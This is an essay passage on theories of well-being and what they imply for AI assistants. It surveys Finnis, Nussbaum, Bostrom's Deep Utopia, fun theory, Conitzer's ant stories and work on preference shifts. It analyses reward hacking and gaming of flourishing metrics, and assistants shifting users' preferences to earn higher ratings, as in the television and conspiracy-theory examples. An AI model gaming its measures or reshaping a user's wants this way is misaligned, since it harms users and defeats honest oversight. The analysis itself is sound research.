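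For many people, much of the value of staying in reality seems to lie in being with particular people who are really there. A defender of the status quo explanation can reply that little of the old life remains to hold on to once everyone has left. Either way, someone who cares about reality in general should have the same reason to stay out in both cases, and that reason was apparently not enough for about a quarter of the participants.

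Philosophers do not seem to judge these cases much better than laypeople do. Löhr tested this in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople's, and 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or resisted the story, compared with 39% of laypeople.

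The surveys are some evidence against hedonism, because most people choose reality when they would be just as happy either way. They also make it hard to claim that contact with reality outweighs any amount of pleasure. But they don't test Nozick's claim that reality matters whether or not we desire it. Testing that would require asking participants whether someone who doesn't care about reality at all is missing anything. Participants who chose reality for Boris may have assumed that he would want it, in which case a preferentist can agree with their choice.

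### Drawing up a list

Philosophers who draw up lists of goods therefore rely mostly on other arguments. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), John Finnis keeps asking why people do things until he reaches reasons that need no further justification. He arrives at seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Practical reasonableness means using one's own intelligence to choose how to act and to shape one's character.

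Finnis thinks these goods are self-evident, so he does not derive them from anything else, but he does defend knowledge indirectly. Someone who seriously argues that truth is not worth knowing apparently thinks that this truth is worth knowing, which undermines her position. She could reply that she is arguing for some other reason, such as saving her listeners from wasting their time.

Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) lists accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations, and what he calls the components of human existence, which include autonomy and liberty. He thinks people discover such goods by reflecting on what makes a life worth living, often by separating a good from the things that usually come with it. For example, he imagines that he keeps making a mess of his life and that someone else could run it better. He would still not hand over control, so he concludes that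 autonomy has value of its own. Ana has handed over control of her life, and by Griffin's reasoning good results cannot fully make up for that.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that she thinks every government owes its citizens, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others, play and control over one's environment. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. A person who is fasting may be as badly nourished as one who is starving, but the person fasting could eat. Nussbaum wants governments to secure the opportunity and let people decide whether to use it. She also sets a minimum for each capability and does not accept that plenty of one makes up for too little of another.

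On this approach, leaving her decisions to an assistant is a problem for Ana only if she could not take them back. If she has forgotten how to make them, or no longer knows anyone who would help her, she is no more free to decide for herself than a starving person without food is free to eat.

The lists overlap a good deal, as this comparison of their most relevant items shows.

| List | Agency | Relations with others | Contact with reality |
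|---|---|---|---|
| Finnis | Practical reasonableness | Friendship | Knowledge |
| Parfit | Developing one's abilities, keeping one's liberty | Mutual love, being a good parent | Knowledge, freedom from deception |
| Griffin | Autonomy and liberty | Deep personal relations | Understanding |
| Nussbaum | Practical reason, control over one's environment | Affiliation | Use of the senses, imagination and thought |

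Critics often call objective lists arbitrary. The overlap between Finnis's, Parfit's and Griffin's lists is some evidence against this, but it is weaker than it looks because all three taught at Oxford and drew on much the same philosophical tradition.

All four lists include agency and relationships. Contact with reality is usually a condition on other goods rather than a separate entry. For example, knowledge requires a true belief, and friendship requires a real friend. None of the lists includes surprise. Play comes closest, so the lists offer less support for the view that an AI should preserve surprise than for the view that it should preserve agency.

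It also matters whether a good on the list is a relationship or an experience. Kraut (2024) sees no value in virtue that never involves conscious thoughts or feelings, and makes the same objection to listing knowledge, love and accomplishment. He would instead list intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment. An artificial companion might well give Ana the feeling of being loved. But if the good is a deep relationship in which each person matters to the other, as Griffin thought, she would need a companion to whom she actually mattered.

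### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose Ana's doctor persuades her to make all her own decisions for a year. She makes them well, takes no satisfaction in any of them, and is glad to stop when the year ends. An objective list theorist may have to say that the year was better for her in one important respect. Railton objected to this kind of view in *Facts and Values* (1986), arguing that a person's good must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Otherwise, he wrote, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

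Objective list theorists can answer with cases where the fault seems to lie in the person's response. A severely depressed father may feel nothing when his daughter hugs him. It is natural to say that her love is still good for him and that his illness keeps him from feeling it. Railton's condition allows for this case, since the father would presumably respond if he were well. Ana's case is harder because she is not ill.

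Ronald Dworkin, in *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), distinguished two views of how a person's endorsement of a good affects its value to her. On the additive view, the good improves her life even without her endorsement, and endorsing it adds to the improvement. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin defended, the good does not improve her life unless she endorses it. He added that her endorsement does not count if someone got it by weakening her ability to think about the matter. So if a system gradually trained Ana to like being managed, her liking it would not prove that it had done her good.

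The constitutive view leads naturally to a hybrid theory. Parfit suggested that hedonists and objective list theorists might each be half right. A person may not benefit from enjoying something worthless, or from a worthwhile activity she doesn't enjoy. Well-being could consist of having knowledge, using one's reason, loving and being loved, and being aware of beauty, while strongly wanting these things.

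Susan Wolf gives a similar account of what makes a life meaningful. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she writes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person who spends her life copying out *War and Peace* by hand may be completely absorbed, but Wolf doubts that the activity is worthwhile. A doctor's work is plainly worthwhile, but a doctor who is bored and alienated cannot find meaning in it. Wolf regards meaning as only one part of a good life, so her account does not require every harmless pleasure to be meaningful.

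*The Desire Machine* starts from desire theories and arrives at a hybrid view. The paper describes a machine that performs minor brain surgery on its users so that they want everything that actually happens. They return to the real world with all their desires satisfied, have no reason to change anything, and sink into lethargy. Unlike users of Nozick's experience machine, they are not deceived about anything. A desire theorist apparently has to recommend the operation.

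She could object that no one should change her desires so abruptly, and that new desires should grow coherently out of old ones. But few adults' desires are a coherent extension of the ones they had at five, and nobody thinks they should have kept those. A lack of coherence is also at most a reason not to have the operation. It doesn't make her life afterwards any worse, and if having more satisfied desires is what makes a life better, she would still be better off.

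The paper's solution is to treat a person's well-being as the sum of her satisfied desires, with more fitting desires counting for more. A desire is fitting to the extent that its object deserves to be wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana once wanted to run her own life, with a strength of 9 out of 10, and she did. Two years later that desire has gone, and she wants smooth weeks just as strongly, and gets them. If only strength counts, she scores 9 both times. If strength is multiplied by fittingness, and running her own life has a fittingness of 0.8 and having smooth weeks 0.3, her score falls from 7.2 to 2.7, even though she got what she wanted both times.

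What is fitting to want can depend on who wants it, as dog food is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. But a defender of a hybrid theory still has to explain why 0.8 and 0.3 are the right numbers, and cannot do so by saying that Ana prefers one thing to the other. The theory therefore needs an account of what is worth wanting as much as an objective list does.

A hybrid theory does have an advantage as a guide for AI. Under a pure list theory, an assistant could try to improve Ana's life by making her take decisions she hates. Under a hybrid theory, this would do little for her unless she came to care about making them. The assistant would have more reason to avoid weakening her interest in running her own life, and to leave decisions to her while she still has that interest.

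### Norms for an assistant

Developers might be able to reject preferences as the target of alignment without adopting any list of goods. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, try to do this. They identify four claims that make up the preferentist approach, though few researchers hold all of them explicitly:

- People's behaviour is roughly what one would expect from someone maximising the satisfaction of her preferences.
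- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
- An AI aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI aligned with many people does the same with their combined preferences.

The first claim usually takes the form of a model called Boltzmann rationality, which allows for random mistakes. The probability that a person makes choice c is

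P(c) ∝ e^(β × E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is how good she expects the result to be, and β measures how reliably she chooses what is better. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If one option is better by 1, a person with β = 0 picks it half the time, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic. People answer differently depending on how a question is worded, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and misjudge small probabilities. Many everyday decisions are also too complicated for anyone to work out the best choice, so people use rules of thumb. An AI that ignores this will mistake habits and confusions for preferences.

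Building the mistakes into the model is difficult. The formula depends only on β multiplied by utility, and multiplying both by −1 leaves the result unchanged. Someone who reliably pursues what she wants therefore behaves like someone who wants the opposite and reliably chooses against it. Nobody believes the second description of an ordinary person, but her choices alone do not rule it out, and the paper cites a proof that preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule it out either. An AI therefore has to assume something about how people think before it can infer their wants from their behaviour.

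A single utility score also requires that people can rank everything. Suppose Ana cannot decide between a demanding job in Porto and a comfortable one at home. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra €100 a year for the Porto job should make her choose it. It probably won't, because she has not yet worked out how to weigh challenge against comfort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go, and some values may have no common measure. An assistant that gives each job a score makes that trade-off for her.

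They dispute the second claim, arguing that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility, and that useful AI systems could have preferences that are consistent only within a limited task. Expected utility theory also provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so it applies equally to a sadist's preferences and a nurse's.

When one person's preferences change or differ from one setting to another, it is unclear which of them an AI serving her should satisfy. Combining many people's preferences is harder still, because the computation is intractable, people can gain by misreporting what they want, and the total may not reflect anyone's welfare.

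Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose norms suited to an AI's social role in place of preferences. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, and a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would help negotiate these standards. Many AI systems would follow different standards, and no single system would try to satisfy humanity as a whole.

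A good accountant does not need a theory of well-being to know not to hide a loss from a client who would rather not hear about it. Similarly, an assistant could follow a norm against secretly managing Ana's friends. People could support that norm whether they think friendship is good for everyone or only for those who want it.

These norms are about how an assistant ought to behave, so they differ from an objective list of what makes Ana's life go well. An assistant could follow every norm while she drifted into a life that Griffin or Nussbaum would consider impoverished. Negotiators could also leave agency out of the standards if most of them cared more about convenience. Anyone who thinks this would be a mistake has to appeal to something besides the agreement, such as Ana's idealised preferences or an objective good.

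Much of the paper's case is also compatible with a desire theory of well-being. The paper gives good reasons to doubt that developers can infer what people want from their choices, or represent it as a single number. Those reasons do not show that anything is good for people apart from what they want.

### Measuring flourishing

Some researchers want to measure directly how well people's lives are going and judge AI systems by the result. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's widely used measure of flourishing covers happiness with life, physical and mental health, sense of purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. VanderWeele treats the first five as ends in themselves and financial security as a means to them.

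*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) builds on this work. Its Flourishing Metrics cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They combine people's own reports with records and observations of behaviour, partly because reports can miss slow damage. For example, a person who talks mostly to a chatbot may not feel lonely now, but may become worse at getting on with people. A second measure, Return on Flourishing, compares an AI system's effect on flourishing with its costs and risks, as an investor compares profit with the money put in.

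The proposal includes safeguards against offsetting losses in one area with gains in another. Suppose Ana's assistant raises her happiness from 6 to 9 and lowers the quality of her relationships from 7 to 5. Her average rises from 6.5 to 7, so a system that maximised the average would score this as an improvement. A rule against serious losses in any one area would forbid it. Nussbaum's separate minimums work the same way.

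But the choice of areas still matters. Ruan and colleagues include agency in their general description of flourishing, but neither agency nor surprise is one of their six headings. An assistant might keep Ana healthy, cheerful, solvent and on good terms with her friends while making nearly all her decisions. The safeguards will not protect agency unless one of the six headings covers it.

The paper is also unclear about what the scores are for. It says that flourishing should become a "governing objective function" for AI systems, but also that the Return on Flourishing is not a ready-made reward function. The second statement is safer, since the researchers have not yet calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial. They also worry about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

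Preference ratings already have this problem. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one preference model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained other models to imitate it. When they generated many answers and kept the one that an imitation scored highest, the true score roughly followed

true score = d × (a − b × d)

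where d measures how far the selection had moved from the assistant's original answers, and a and b depend on the models. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, for example, the true score is 1.5 at d = 1, reaches 2 at d = 2, and is back to 0 at d = 4. The imitation's own score keeps rising, so it gives no warning of the decline.

A list of goods can go wrong in the same way, even if the list is correct. Suppose developers measure friendship by the hours a person spends with friends, and agency by the number of decisions she makes. An assistant trained on these measures could fill Ana's calendar with dull dinners with friends and ask her to approve forty small choices a day, all from options it had picked. If the developers instead asked her whether she felt in control, the assistant could learn to make her feel that way without giving her more control. A rule against trading friendship for agency would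 not help, because both scores would rise.

Using several measures makes this harder, since an assistant would have to game all of them at once. For example, developers could see how Ana manages during a week without the assistant, or ask her friends whether she still calls them. But a capable system under enough pressure to score well may still game them all, because it is hard to measure what Ana could have done or what her friends could have refused.

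The scores are more trustworthy if developers use them only to check systems trained in some other way. Ruan and colleagues suggest monitoring flourishing after release and treating a decline as an early warning. A decline among people randomly given the assistant, compared with people who went without it, would be strong evidence of harm, because nobody would have trained the assistant to raise those scores. This protection weakens if companies keep releasing whichever version scores best, since that also optimises for the scores, only more slowly.

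## The view that a world without scarcity must leave people a life of their own

An assistant trained on a poor measure of friendship can damage a person's friendships, and it can do even more damage to a good that its designers never thought to measure. Some writers on the far future start from this worry. They imagine that AI has ended poverty, illness and work, and ask whether anyone would want to live in that world. They think people already care about agency, surprise and independent company, and that a powerful AI could easily destroy these goods if its designers didn't account for them.

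### Fun theory

Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 on what he called fun theory, the study of how to design a future that people would enjoy living in. LessWrong's page on *Fun Theory* explains his concern that fewer people will work towards a good future if nobody can imagine one. George Orwell had complained that writers cannot describe a utopia where an ordinary person would want to be, and critics of longer lives often predict endless boredom. Yudkowsky also wanted to answer religious believers who say that suffering is necessary for freedom and self-reliance. He replied that even someone designing a world for those purposes would plainly not design ours.

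Fun theory assumes that human value has many parts. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing a million random digits takes a program about as long as the digits. According to the thesis, no short program captures what people care about, so an instruction like "keep people satisfied" leaves most of it out.

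The same entry compares losing part of human value to dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% like your friend. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay its best experience forever. A mind that did not care whether its feelings were about anything real might feel that it had found the perfect lover when nobody was there. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three qualities whose loss would each remove most of the future's expected value. Ana's case suggests another, the wish to steer one's own life. A helper that understood everything about her except that wish could give her a varied week with real friends and nothing to decide.

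The phone number is a misleading comparison for ordinary life. Plenty of people have few friends or little novelty, and their lives are not worthless. The danger comes from a powerful helper that arranges everything around an incomplete goal. Suppose it divides 100 hours of Ana's week between comfort and challenge so as to maximise

w₁ × ln(hours of comfort) + w₂ × ln(hours of challenge)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and the logarithms mean that each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The best division gives each good a share of the hours equal to its weight. If the right weight for challenge is 0.4 and the designers use 0.1, Ana gets 10 hours of it instead of 40. If they leave challenge out, she gets none, and a more capable helper will only be more thorough about it. Leaving a good out can therefore do much more harm than giving it somewhat too little weight. Yudkowsky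 himself claims only that some single omissions would ruin the future, and that others would not.

One might hope that any intelligent mind would get bored, since trying new things is useful. Yudkowsky's answer is that a mind which explores only because it is useful will stop once exploring no longer pays. Suppose an agent has 1,000 evenings to fill. Each kind of evening has a fixed value, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent tries n kinds and then repeats the best, so its expected total is

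n/2 + (1,000 − n) × n/(n + 1)

This is highest when n is about 44, so the agent repeats its favourite evening 956 times. With a million evenings, it would try about 1,400 kinds, using 0.14% of its evenings. A changing world would give it reason to keep looking longer, but unlike people, it would still not want novelty for its own sake.

### Reasons behind the laws

*31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses Yudkowsky's essays into advice for anyone imagining a better world. He begins by asking readers to picture a typical day for someone who is used to living there. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but the news would not keep him happy two months later. Ana's ratings in her first week with the assistant may similarly reflect relief at being rid of her chores.

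Yudkowsky also recommends clearing away drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than trying to eliminate work altogether. *High Challenge* imagines machines taking over all labour while people play computer games to avoid boredom. Good games have difficult parts, so people get programs to play those parts. If this continues, players end up staring at a screen that shows they have won. Yudkowsky argues that people care about what happens along the way, like a runner who does not want a lift to the finish line. One reader objected that memories of the effort are part of the final state, but by that standard an implanted memory would be just as good.

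Another law is that people should become stronger over time and do things with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they understand. Hunter-gatherers made their own bows and flutes, while most people today depend on devices they could not build. According to a summary of *Living By Your Own Strength*, our civilisation needs specialists, but a much richer one might be able to reverse this trend.

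Extra options can also make people worse off. Yudkowsky thinks that an easy way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who never uses it. Ana may enjoy writing a letter in Portuguese less if she knows that the assistant could produce a better one in seconds. A designer therefore can't answer this concern just by pointing out that she can always decline the help.

The most ambitious of these laws is that human minds should not have to compete with vastly superior ones. *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, the rich society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where superintelligent AIs called Minds run almost everything and people mainly want not to feel useless. Yudkowsky finds the same fault in Narnia, where the lion Aslan could have defeated the White Witch without the four children, who are "just along for the ride". He asks whether readers would still want the Minds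 around if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them.

Yudkowsky does not want to ban greater minds forever. He would prefer a powerful AI that is not a person and stays out of human affairs, while people grow into greater minds themselves at a pace they can enjoy. One reader objected that somebody would want to grow as fast as possible, leaving everyone else to live beside a vastly superior human. Another thought people need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. Both objections suggest that his arrangement would need a powerful enforcer, which would make it hard to keep superior minds out of people's lives.

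The last relevant law is to change the environment before changing minds, and to prefer small mental changes to large ones. A designer could alter people so that they don't mind being unnecessary, but Yudkowsky thinks such changes are much harder to get right than changes to bodies or surroundings. Other laws are about letting people plan their own futures, leaving them pleasant surprises and not giving them artificially perfect partners.

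The laws are supported mostly by intuitions and stories. That is a weakness, because a life that is good to read about can be bad to live. Yudkowsky recognises the difference, writing that being overshadowed by gods is undesirable in fiction and "probably in real life".

### Why the goods count

Fun theory produces something that looks like an objective list, but Yudkowsky writes that we have "nothing except our own preferences" from which to construct the future. Evolution happened to give people a taste for novelty, and a mind that lacks it is not mistaken about what is good. When we call such a mind's endless repetition dull, we are judging by human values, and Yudkowsky thinks any standard of improvement we could use must also come from human minds.

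Yudkowsky worries that if everyone stopped caring about love, nobody would want it back. This gives people who care about love now a practical reason to protect it, whichever theory of well-being is right.

Yudkowsky's position is therefore close to the preferentist one, especially when preferences are idealised. He adds a prediction about what most people would want on reflection, and warns that a system that learns only their most obvious wants will miss much of it. I think we should treat the laws as defaults. An assistant should assume that Ana wants challenges and some control over her life until it has good evidence that she doesn't, because wrongly leaving these things out would do her so much harm. If she doesn't want them after reflection, defenders of fun theory must make the same concession as preferentists.

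Grounding goods in what people value also makes them vulnerable to technology that changes what people value.

### A world that does not need anyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is well known for warning that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes instead that its development goes well and leads to a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. People in this world can also reshape their own natures.

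*Eutopia is Scary*, one of Yudkowsky's fun theory essays, warns against imagining the future as merely safe and comfortable, and Bostrom's problem also goes beyond having enough food and free time. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". A culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could largely deal with it. "Deep redundancy" is harder because it also affects what people do in their free time. Tiny robots could keep Ana fit while she sleeps, and brain editing could make her fluent in Portuguese without study. She could still run or study, but she would no longer need to do either to get those results.

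In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. People have always had to earn a living and look after their bodies, which gives their days structure. Bostrom describes purpose as having something worthwhile to achieve that takes sustained effort and draws on one's abilities. If Ana can always get the same result by asking, that kind of purpose seems to disappear. She could have the wish to be useful removed from her brain, but that might only stop her from noticing her problem without solving it.

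Bostrom thinks several sources of value would survive in a world without scarcity. One is pleasure, which he suspects people dismiss too quickly because they picture drug addicts and have never felt the pleasures that future technology could provide. Another is what he calls experience texture, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding a deep truth. People in such a world could have minds and senses far better suited to this than anyone has today, though they might only receive these experiences passively.

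Bostrom proposes artificial purpose to give people something to do. A golfer adopts the goal of getting a ball into 18 holes and accepts that carrying it there by hand does not count. People in utopia could likewise adopt goals that rule out asking an AI for help. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that climbers already value reaching the top of Everest on foot, although they could hire a helicopter. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that an easy alternative spoils a challenge.

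Alexander doubts that sport would survive if performance could be predicted perfectly. If a computer could tell exactly how much anyone would lift after two years of ideal training, a weightlifting contest would mostly test who missed the fewest sessions. He is more interested in Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia's technology does not work and a fall can kill. The risk there would be real, but people would have to decide whether to rescue a climber who changes her mind at the bottom of a crevasse.

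Bostrom also thinks people can give each other purposes that they did not simply invent for themselves. Suppose Tomas is getting married and wants Ana to write a speech, and Ana wants him to have what he wants. An AI could write a better speech, but Tomas wants one from Ana, so she has a reason to write it herself. Traditions can also give people purposes if they require the members of a community to take part themselves, since a robot that performs a family's rituals does not continue the family's tradition.

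In the simplest version of this, one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save from sadness. Alexander finds this gimmicky. *Amputation of Destiny* makes a similar complaint, that giving people little roles that any Mind could perform better will not supply meaning. I think this objection doesn't apply to the speech, because Tomas wants to know what Ana thinks of him and only she can tell him. It would apply if Tomas had asked only to give her something to do. This source of purpose also depends on people continuing to want things from one another. If Tomas came to prefer artificial friends, Ana would lose one of the few things that only she could do.

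Finally, Bostrom expects people to notice "quiet values", which he says are hidden by more urgent concerns as stars are hidden by the sun. Once nobody has to prevent disasters or pay bills, it may make sense to care more about honouring one's ancestors, or about the shape of one's life as a work of art. Alexander's example is a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, something no machine could do for them.

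### Does this add up to a meaningful life?

Appreciating beauty and keeping up traditions may still seem less worthwhile than doing good. According to Hammerton, Bostrom considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. If AI does everything better, human effort may produce no value. Bostrom replies that a virtuous person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that utopia would offer more opportunities for this than the present world. He then develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which does not require a person to bring about anything good.

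Hammerton thinks this shows that at least one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, but objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom therefore gives someone who accepts Metz's theory no strong reason to abandon it. Hammerton has a similar objection to the claim that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. Judging that claim requires an account of how to weigh the different goods in a life, which Bostrom does not provide. On Nussbaum's approach, for example, no amount of pleasure would make up for falling below the minimum level of practical reason, while a hedonist would not count a lack of meaning as a loss in itself.

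The book also lacks a conventional conclusion, and Hammerton thinks many readers will remain unconvinced that deep redundancy deserves so much attention. Among the reviews that the economist Robin Hanson collects in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* is a complaint that Bostrom surveys possible answers but leaves the main question open. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he wrote the book to help whoever eventually has to choose a future to aim for think about it with an open mind, rather than to defend a thesis. That aim is reasonable, but it means the book gives designers a list of things to protect without telling them which to give up when they conflict.

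People may also differ in how much purpose they need. A review of *Deep Utopia* (2024) on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that Bostrom relies too much on the current values of rich Western societies. The reviewer thinks some Eastern traditions, which discourage attachment to purpose, offer a better answer than most of Bostrom's main ones. These traditions are also a reason not to assume that every good human life includes purpose. But learning to live without purpose through long reflection is different from no longer wanting it because an AI assistant has made it pointless.

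### Goods that nobody can yet imagine

Bostrom's quiet values are familiar, but the best things about a good future might not be, and some might shock us. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but parts of it would disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky expects a good future to have the same effect on us because it would be better in ways that offend our present views.

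Yudkowsky tried inventing a world of this kind. Its people kept scientific knowledge secret and had no textbooks, because telling someone a result was like giving away the end of a film. This offended his belief that science should be public, but he later began to wonder whether the secrecy was a good idea. He warns that a change being shocking doesn't prove it is an improvement, because most possible changes would make things worse.

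One reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how we know that Franklin would be wrong to be horrified. Another answered that moral progress mostly removes taboos that get in the way of what people ultimately value. A third replied that the people who held those taboos probably regarded them as ultimate values too. Yudkowsky's change of mind about textbooks is similarly ambiguous. He may have discovered that he cared more about the joy of finding things out than about public knowledge, or he may have grown used to an appealing story.

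In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tells seven short stories that put humans in the helper's role, serving ants. The humans do what the ants would want, as the ants themselves understand it, which is what most alignment researchers hope AI will do for people. He assumes that each arrangement works as intended and asks whether the ants should be pleased with it.

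| What guides or limits the humans | What happens |
|---|---|
| They do only familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease wipes out colonies, and the humans never learn why |
| They seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters near ant colonies | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| They may study the world, but must help the ants as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
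| They may only give the ants information | They can point out food but cannot explain infection |
| They may use their science, but only through actions ants can recognise | They lead sick ants away but cannot make an antifungal |
| They may do anything that leaves ant hills as they are | They protect the ants from every danger, and the ants never leave Earth |
| They do what a council decides the ants would want if they understood | They send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light, though the council disagreed about it |

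The anteater farms are a familiar kind of failure, in which a helper pursues a reward in a way its designers would hate. Conitzer argues that the ants could not have foreseen this failure or understood it afterwards. Most of the other arrangements avoid such harm by restricting the humans to what ants can understand, but this also prevents the humans from giving the ants a medicine that would save them.

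The sixth story shows a risk of writing a list of goods into an AI. The humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred, so they cannot offer the ants a slightly different hill on another planet, though the ants might have liked it. Similarly, if designers defined friendship as what Ana and her friends do now, an AI could protect their dinners but prevent them from finding something better.

The council in the seventh story tries to avoid this by working out the ants' idealised preferences. Conitzer doubts that there is always an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant. This is a more extreme form of Rosati's problem about informed selves. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

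Conitzer thinks much depends on whether moral realism is true, that is, whether there are facts about right and wrong independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover them and act on them, though people might not like what it found. Conitzer's example is an AI that concludes it should let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards. Yudkowsky would not expect intelligence alone to lead an AI to human goods, because he thinks they depend on values that most possible minds would not share.

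People may never be in quite the ants' position. Conitzer grants that AI might be only somewhat more intelligent than people, who could then follow its reasoning with enough help. He doubts this, and notes that after a century physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. But physicists can use it to make accurate predictions and can explain to others what puzzles them about it, and ants can't do anything like that.

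Conitzer also assumes that people's brains stay roughly as they are. Yudkowsky hopes instead that people will grow into greater minds. A much more intelligent Ana might no longer care about what she wants now, but she could discover new goods as she grew and decide at each step whether to go further. An assistant that let her forget how to make decisions would take away much of her ability to do this, even if it protected every good anyone could name when she first switched it on.

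## Whether optimising for satisfaction makes people dependent and predictable

An assistant can make Ana more satisfied by giving her more of what she wants, or by changing her so that she wants something easier to provide. A change in what a person wants, caused by the system serving her, is called a preference shift. If systems get higher scores for causing such shifts, people could become dependent on their assistants and easy to predict without anyone intending it. We can calculate when a system would gain by changing people, but we need evidence to know whether it does change them.

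### Wants that are cheap to meet

Suppose an assistant plans Ana's evenings for 12 weeks and is scored on the sum of her weekly ratings. The numbers are invented. At the start she likes demanding evenings, such as a Portuguese class or dinner with a friend who argues with her. These are hard to arrange well, so she rates a week of them 6 out of 10. She would rate a week of undemanding television 3. But after two weeks of television she gets used to it and rates each further week 9. By then she would rate a week of classes and arguments only 2.

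If the assistant keeps arranging demanding evenings, it scores 12 × 6 = 72. If it switches to television, it scores 2 × 3 + 10 × 9 = 96. Training that favours whichever behaviour earned the higher total can teach the assistant to switch, even if it has no plan to change her and no notion of what a preference is.

Whether the switch was good for Ana depends on which of her preferences judge it.

| Whose preferences judge the 12 weeks | Demanding evenings | Television |
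|---|---|---|
| Ana's at the start | 72 | 36 |
| Ana's in each week as she lives it | 72 | 96 |
| Ana's at the end | 72 | 108 |

In the last row, each Ana judges her own column. The Ana who kept her classes never changed her mind, but the Ana who loves television would give 12 weeks of classes only 24. Each Ana is therefore glad of the life she got, and asking her at the end will not reveal a mistake.

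### Eight ways to judge a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. In an assistance game, θ stands for what a person wants and never changes. In their model it stands for everything in a person that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. The rule

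T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in condition θ, leads to a new state s′ and a new condition θ′. Two versions of the same person can then score the same event differently.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first theory scores −100 because he does not want to see it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at 100. Three recommendations therefore total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will start showing them. Most people would object to this on Bob's behalf, but we cannot explain why from the numbers alone. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. The same numbers would fit a girl who hates her first piano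 lesson and loves all the others.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should aim for when people change.

| Notion | Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards early changes that make her easier to please later |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
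| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock her in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and can still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | Those of the present moment, with no regard for the future | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
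| Privileged reward | One set that designers consider correct, such as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | All versions of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

An AI system judged by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing those preferences and then satisfying the new ones. But this rule can also hold people to preferences that are bad for them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that goes by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The same rule keeps someone who starts out as a conspiracy theorist from changing his mind.

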